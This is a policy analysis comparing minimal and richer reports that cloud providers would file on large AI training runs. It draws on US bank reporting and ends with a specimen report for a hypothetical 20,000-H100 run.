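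Officials could also compare what a customer tells its provider with what the customer says later. If Example Labs told its provider in March that it was building an office assistant, and told a regulator in September that the same model was for cyber defence, an official would have good reason to ask what had changed. The comparison is most revealing when the customer made the earlier statement for business reasons, such as getting engineering help, because once customers know that an answer goes to the government, their lawyers will probably give everyone the same text.

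For this purpose, the provider would only need to keep its sales notes and questionnaires long enough to compare with later statements, and hand them over when an official lawfully requested them. BSA wanted to cut the draft's two-year retention period for identity records to a maximum of 90 days. A developer may spend longer than that refining and testing a model before release, so under a 90-day limit the provider could delete the March statement before anyone had a later one to compare it with.

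## The minimal and the richer report compared

A provider can fill in some parts of a training-run report from its own files and others only by asking its customer. In the table below, the first seven rows make up the minimal report, and the richer report adds the rest.

| Field | Where the provider gets it | Kind | How an official could check it | What a government learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
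| Customer's legal name | Contract, company register | Provider record | Search the register | Whom to question |
| Owners and ultimate parent | Customer's declaration | Customer statement | Share registers, payment records | Who controls the developer |
| Existence of a training run | Power and network readings | Provider estimate | Developer's report | That a new model is probably on its way |
| Operations | Chip-hours and published chip speed | Provider estimate | Invoices, developer's total | Whether the run could have crossed a threshold |
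| Dates of access to the machines | Allocation logs | Provider record | Invoices | When the customer could train |
| Dates of the run itself | Customer's plan before the run, power readings after it | Customer statement, later a provider estimate | Developer's logs | When to expect a finished model |
| Location | Property records | Provider record | Visit the building | Which authorities can inspect the machines |
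| Number and model of accelerators | Inventory, allocation logs | Provider record | Inspection, chip maker's sales records | How fast the customer could reach a threshold |
| Network | Network plan | Provider record | Inspection | Whether the machines could train one large model |
| Intended use | Sales notes, questionnaire | Customer statement | Comparison with the released product | What the customer chose to disclose |
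| Safety tests and safeguards | Customer's documents | Customer statement | Developer's records, tests of the finished model | What the customer planned |
| Provider's own security | Policies, logs, audits | Provider record | Audit report, inspection | How well the provider protects the machines |
| Customer's security and past thefts | Customer's answers | Customer statement | Audit of the developer | What the customer admits |

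The minimal report includes a customer statement about ownership, and the richer one adds several fields that the provider knows firsthand. The two reports are also more similar than they look, because a provider that explains its estimate of operations has to give the chip-hours behind it, and 43.2 million H100 chip-hours over 90 days works out to an average of 20,000 chips. The main dispute is therefore about purpose, safety and the customer's security.

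### The case for the minimal report

A provider could file most of a minimal report on the day it hands over the machines. For the richer report, it has to wait for the customer's engineers to draft answers on safety and security and for the customer's lawyers to review them, which could easily use up the 15 days that BIS allowed in its 2024 proposal. But an official who needs the name and the size at once can usually wait a few weeks for the rest, so the delay is a better reason to send the short part first than to leave the rest out. The minimal report can also be delayed, since a provider that sells through a reseller may have to wait for the developer's name.

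The minimal report is cheap because it reuses billing data, though the saving matters little beside a rental that costs tens of millions of dollars. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, write that controls based on billing data don't require any loss of privacy.

Accuracy is a better argument for the minimal report. An official can multiply chip-hours by a chip's speed to estimate a run's computation, but can do little with a customer's assurance that it takes security seriously. However, the minimal report's fields aren't always more accurate. The richer report's network plan is more reliable than the minimal report's list of owners.

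Either report could harm the customer if it leaked. A competitor that obtained the minimal version would learn how large a run had been and when it ended, and could guess when the model would come out, so the government would have to protect even that version. A leak of the richer report could do much more harm, because it could name the people allowed to copy the weights or describe an earlier theft, which would help someone steal the model.

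The most serious problem with the richer report is that the provider's signature can make a customer's untested claims look tested, even when nobody has lied. Suppose an official has time for one inspection and must choose between two customers. One gave the provider a detailed security policy, which the provider copied into its report and certified. The other declined to answer. The official will probably inspect the second customer, although the first may never have followed its policy.

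Clear labels would reduce this risk, but officials might not see them. Investigators can read some fields of a bank report on a search screen without opening the report, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress. If an agency stored training reports in a similar database, an answer could appear on the screen without its label. Putting the source into the answer itself would be safer, for example "Customer states that four employees can copy the weights."

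### The case for the richer report

A government that receives many reports has to decide which to review first, and the minimal report contains little besides ownership and size to base that decision on. This hardly matters when there are few reports, because officials can read them all. A run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $56 million on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, and few companies can spend that much. Ranking reports will matter more if the threshold stays the same while training runs grow.

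Some facts in the provider's own records would be a better basis for ranking than a stated purpose, which the customer can word to suit itself. For example, the provider can see from an order whether the customer is requesting significantly more computing power than developers typically use for the leading models of the day, which Egan and Heim include among their warning signs.

Supporters of a richer report can also argue that it gives officials more to compare with the developer's account. But a comparison is informative only if the two companies got their answers separately. If the provider copies the developer's security policy and the developer sends the same policy to a regulator, the two accounts will match whether or not the developer follows the policy. The provider counts chips and hours itself, so a match on those is evidence that the developer's account is accurate. This is a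 reason to include the configuration in the report, but it doesn't support including safety plans.

Finally, the richer report would put the customer's answers on record. A customer that wrote in March that it wouldn't train mainly on biological data can't easily claim in October that nobody asked. The record is stronger evidence if the customer signs it too, because otherwise the government has only the provider's account of what the customer said.

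The 2024 proposal, in AGORA's copy, bans false statements and also cites a general federal law. Under that law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully uses a document containing a materially false statement, in a matter before a federal agency, can face up to five years in prison. The law could apply to the customer as well as the provider, although prosecutors would have trouble reaching a developer abroad. A page signed by the customer would make it much easier to show who made the claim.

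A recorded purpose can also help the provider. Egan and Heim suggest that providers watch for use that doesn't fit what the customer said, such as a pattern typical of training when the customer said it would only run a finished model. A provider has a reasonable chance of noticing that mismatch, but has no comparable way to notice that an office assistant has become a hacking tool.

### What two American bank reports suggest

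American banks have filed both kinds of report for decades. They must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not they suspect anything. The form records who made the transaction, where and for how much. When a bank thinks a transaction may involve crime, it files a suspicious activity report with a narrative explaining its reasons.

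The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects both. The volumes below come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The other figures describe IRS criminal investigators and come from the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |
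| Searches by IRS criminal investigators | 1.0 million | 2.2 million |
| New investigations whose main subject had such a report | 66.8% | 79.7% |
| New investigations that began with such a report | About 1% | About 10% |

The last row combines two published figures. Of all the investigations the IRS opened, 11.7% began with a bank filing. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency report. Banks file far fewer suspicious activity reports than currency reports, so each one was roughly forty times as likely to start an investigation. Guy Ficco, the IRS's chief of criminal investigation, calls these filings "often the first signal that something isn't right", but nearly nine in ten investigations began with something other than a bank filing.

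A provider's report could include judgement and narrative, as these numbers seem to support, but it would have to be much narrower than a bank's. It would cover only facts that the provider can see and that conflict with what the customer told it, such as a payment from an undisclosed company. A bank sees the payments it is judging, whereas a provider doesn't see its customer's content. Even banks can differ on what counts as suspicious, according to Thomson Reuters.

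Currency reports are still useful after an investigation has begun. In GAO's survey, which had a 60% response rate, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports used them at least occasionally to develop leads in existing cases. Officials at many agencies said the reports were more likely to be accurate than other sources, or held information they couldn't get elsewhere. However, an estimated 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports alone.

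Criminals know about the fixed $10,000 threshold and split their deposits to stay below it, and the bank may then report the splitting as suspicious. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 such cases a year from 2019 to 2023. A developer that divided a run to avoid a reporting threshold might likewise leave a trail of oddly sized orders, but nobody would notice it without looking at orders below the threshold.

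The best-known criticism of currency reports is that hardly anyone reads them. Banks and other businesses filed 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. The true share is somewhat higher because some agencies also read copies on their own systems. An office that receives a few dozen reports on training runs a year can read every one, so this criticism doesn't apply to them, but three other lessons from currency reports do.

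Officials don't always use the information they ask for. FinCEN added boxes for gender and industry code to its 57-field form after investigators said they would help their searches. GAO later estimated that about 60% of agencies rarely or never used gender, and about 75% rarely or never used the industry code. The boxes were optional, but FinCEN expected a bank to fill them in if it knew the answer, and 77% of the forms included gender. If reports on AI training runs had an optional box for "safety measures", cautious providers would probably fill it in and few officials would use the answer.

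The cost of currency reporting is disputed. In a 2024 survey of American Bankers Association (ABA) members, currency reports accounted for 25–50% of Bank Secrecy Act compliance costs for more than a quarter of respondents (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The ABA also complains that the forms have many boxes that investigators don't read but that can get a bank into trouble. The ABA lobbies for lighter rules, but GAO's survey supports its complaint about unread boxes.

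Thresholds also go out of date. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972, and GAO calculates that inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023, which would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. However, the IRS reports that in 46% of its new investigations, the main subject had a currency report for less than $20,000, though that doesn't show that the investigators needed the report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the administration was moving towards relaxing the requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). A limit set in operations will go out of date much faster than one set in dollars, because training runs grow so quickly.

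Filing rules need enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce currency reporting from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Even a short form of simple facts would need occasional checks against invoices.

### Labels with a matching certificate

BIS wanted one certificate to cover the whole report. A better form would label each field and include a separate certificate for each label.

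| Label | What the company officer certifies |
|---|---|
| Provider record | We took this from our own records on the date shown, and it matches them. |
| Provider estimate | We calculated this with the method shown. We believe that the true figure lies in the range given. |
| Customer statement | The customer told us this on the date shown, and we have copied it accurately. We have checked only what we list here, and we know of nothing else that contradicts it. |

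The certificate for customer statements makes the provider liable for contradictions it knew about and didn't disclose, such as a payment its billing department had noticed from an undisclosed owner. The provider wouldn't be liable for a lie it couldn't detect. The certificate also replaces the suspicious activity report for most purposes, because a provider that knows of a contradiction has to describe it before it can sign.

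A provider could try to avoid responsibility by labelling everything a customer statement, so the form should preset the label for fields that providers can answer themselves, such as chip-hours and location, and require a reason for any change. A landlord that owns the building but not the servers would have a good reason to mark the chip count as a customer statement, but a cloud company that bought the chips wouldn't.

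Labels add very little work, but they don't make any answer more accurate, such as a customer's false description of its safety tests. An advantage of leaving a field out is that officials can't misread it.

### A short notice, then a completion report

The provider could also report in stages, so that officials get early warning without relying on forecasts for long. Suppose the customer for the 90-day run on 20,000 H100s is Sample Models Ltd, an Irish company that rents the machines from an American provider from 1 April to 29 June.

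1. By 25 March, the provider sends a first notice with the customer's identity, the address, the planned dates and the most operations the allocation would allow.
2. During the run, it sends an update only if something important changes, for example if extra chips or more time raise the limit by a quarter.
3. By 14 July, it sends a completion report with the actual dates and chip-hours, and any measurements of utilisation.
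4. At any stage, an official can ask questions, and the provider has a fixed time to answer.

The completion report would replace the forecast with actual figures, which the 2024 proposal never required, and would show whether a run had been cancelled. The first notice would reach the government a week before training could start, leaving officials time to contact the developer.

The weak point of the minimal report is the power to ask follow-up questions. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS could have used that power to demand the whole richer report through a series of letters. A rule could let officials ask providers only about the providers' own records and direct all other questions to the customer. Officials would also have to know what to ask, and they might not think to ask about the network unless the form already showed that the chips were in two buildings.

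### Two reports with one reference number

The provider and the developer could each report only what they know, and the government could then combine the two reports. To match them, it needs a reference number for each run, which could be the receipt number for the developer's notice. The developer would give that number to every company that rents it machines for the run, and each provider would confirm it with the agency and include it in its own report.

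Matching reports by company name instead, as investigators do with bank reports, would be unreliable because a corporate group may rent through one subsidiary and file through another. Investigators told GAO that currency reports listing many parties tend to produce false matches. One large bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties.

A number also lets the agency add up the parts of a run that the developer has openly divided among several providers, which no provider could do alone. A reseller could pass the number along the chain, so the agency would know who the developer was even if the provider's file named only the reseller.

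If a developer has no legal duty to report its run, the provider would have to require a signed customer notice as a condition of access. A developer might also obtain two numbers for one run, or rent too little from each provider to trigger a report.

Heim and Egan suggest two additions to deal with smaller rentals. Every six months, providers would tell the government how much computing they had sold to each region. These figures could reveal a sudden rise in orders below the threshold but couldn't identify a training run. Providers would also share information about customers approaching the threshold. Two companies could do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names on both lists without revealing the others.

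### When the two accounts disagree

When the agency joins the reports, some details may not match. Most mismatches have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| What the official finds | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's report but no developer's report | The customer ran a finished model, or trained several small ones | The customer trained a large model and didn't declare it | What did the customer run, and can it show the logs? |
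| A developer's report but no provider's report | The developer divided the run, and each provider's share was below the threshold | A provider failed to file | Which machines did the developer use? |
| The developer's run ended on 20 May, but a steady job continued until 27 June | The developer was refining the same model or running experiments | The developer started a second large model | What ran after 20 May? |
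| The two reports give different addresses | One company reported its office instead of the data centre | Part of the run took place at a site that nobody reported | How many chips were at each address? |

None of these mismatches shows which company is wrong. A provider can miscount chips after replacing faulty ones, and a developer can copy the wrong date from its logs. If officials treated every difference as evidence of deceit, the two companies would soon agree on their figures before filing, which would defeat the purpose of having two reports.

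The two reports can also agree when the customer has declared too little, particularly for the number of operations. The provider in the 20,000-chip example can say only that Sample Models probably used between 3.1 × 10^25 and 9.2 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers. If Sample Models had used the higher amount, it could declare the lower one and the reports would still agree. The difference, about 6 × 10^25 operations, is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the provider had measured utilisation and found it between 30% and 40%, the most that Sample Models could hide in this way would fall to about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is still above the European Union's threshold.

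Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, split the checking of AI rules into four tasks:

- confirm that developers produced their declared models in the way they claim;
- confirm that these models have the required properties, for example by checking safety test results;
- confirm that known data centres did no large undeclared work;
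- confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

Joined reports help mainly with the third of these. They also give some support to a developer's claim about its training compute, but they don't help with test results, and no provider files reports on a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a further step, in which power meters and other sensors measure how much computing a site has done and officials compare this with the declared total. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best efficiency and the power draw of a given job as an open problem, so for now the comparison would have a wide margin of error.

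### A specimen report

The specimen below is the completion report for Sample Models' run. This is the minimal version.

| Field | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | TR-0417, which the agency confirmed on 24 March | Provider record |
| Customer | Sample Models Ltd. Its name and number matched the Irish company register on 2 February | Provider record |
| Owners | The two people in Annex A, and no parent company. We inspected both passports | Customer statement |
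| Acting for | Itself. We compared this with our payment and login records | Customer statement |
| Our ties to the customer | None beyond this contract | Provider record |
| Training run | Power and network readings consistent with pre-training. Method and error rate in Annex B | Provider estimate |
| Chip-hours | 43.2 million on H100 SXM, including experiments and tests | Provider record |
| Upper limit on operations | 1.54 × 10^26 with 16-bit numbers, 3.08 × 10^26 with 8-bit | Provider estimate |
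| Likely operations | 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 with 16-bit numbers. We assumed 20% to 60% utilisation | Provider estimate |
| Access to the machines | 1 April to 29 June | Provider record |
| Dates of the main job | 3 April to 27 June, from power readings | Provider estimate |
| Location | 10 Example Road, Columbus, Ohio, for the whole allocation | Provider record |

The richer version contains all of these entries and adds ten more.

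| Field | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 20,000 H100 SXM in 2,500 servers | Provider record |
| Network | All servers on one network, with 400 gigabits a second for each accelerator | Provider record |
| Intended use | An assistant for office work, from a questionnaire of 2 February | Customer statement |
| Biological data | The customer will not train mainly on biological sequence data | Customer statement |
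| Safety tests | A 40-page test plan, which we received on 10 March and did not assess | Customer statement |
| Safeguards | The customer will train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Customer statement |
| Our security | Guards, cameras and a separate network for this customer. The audit in Annex C covers this building | Provider record |
| Our security incidents | We know of no break-in that affected these machines | Provider record |
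| Customer's security | Four employees can copy the weights | Customer statement |
| Customer's security incidents | We asked on 10 March, and the customer declined to answer | Provider record |

In the first notice, the provider would have given planned chip-hours and dates, and the dates of the main job would have come from a statement by the customer.

The refusal in the last row is a provider record because the provider knows that it asked and got no answer. It doesn't show that anyone stole Sample Models' weights, since a lawyer might advise any company not to discuss thefts with a supplier. The official can ask Sample Models directly under the same reference number, and any answer would then be signed by the company that knows whether a theft happened.
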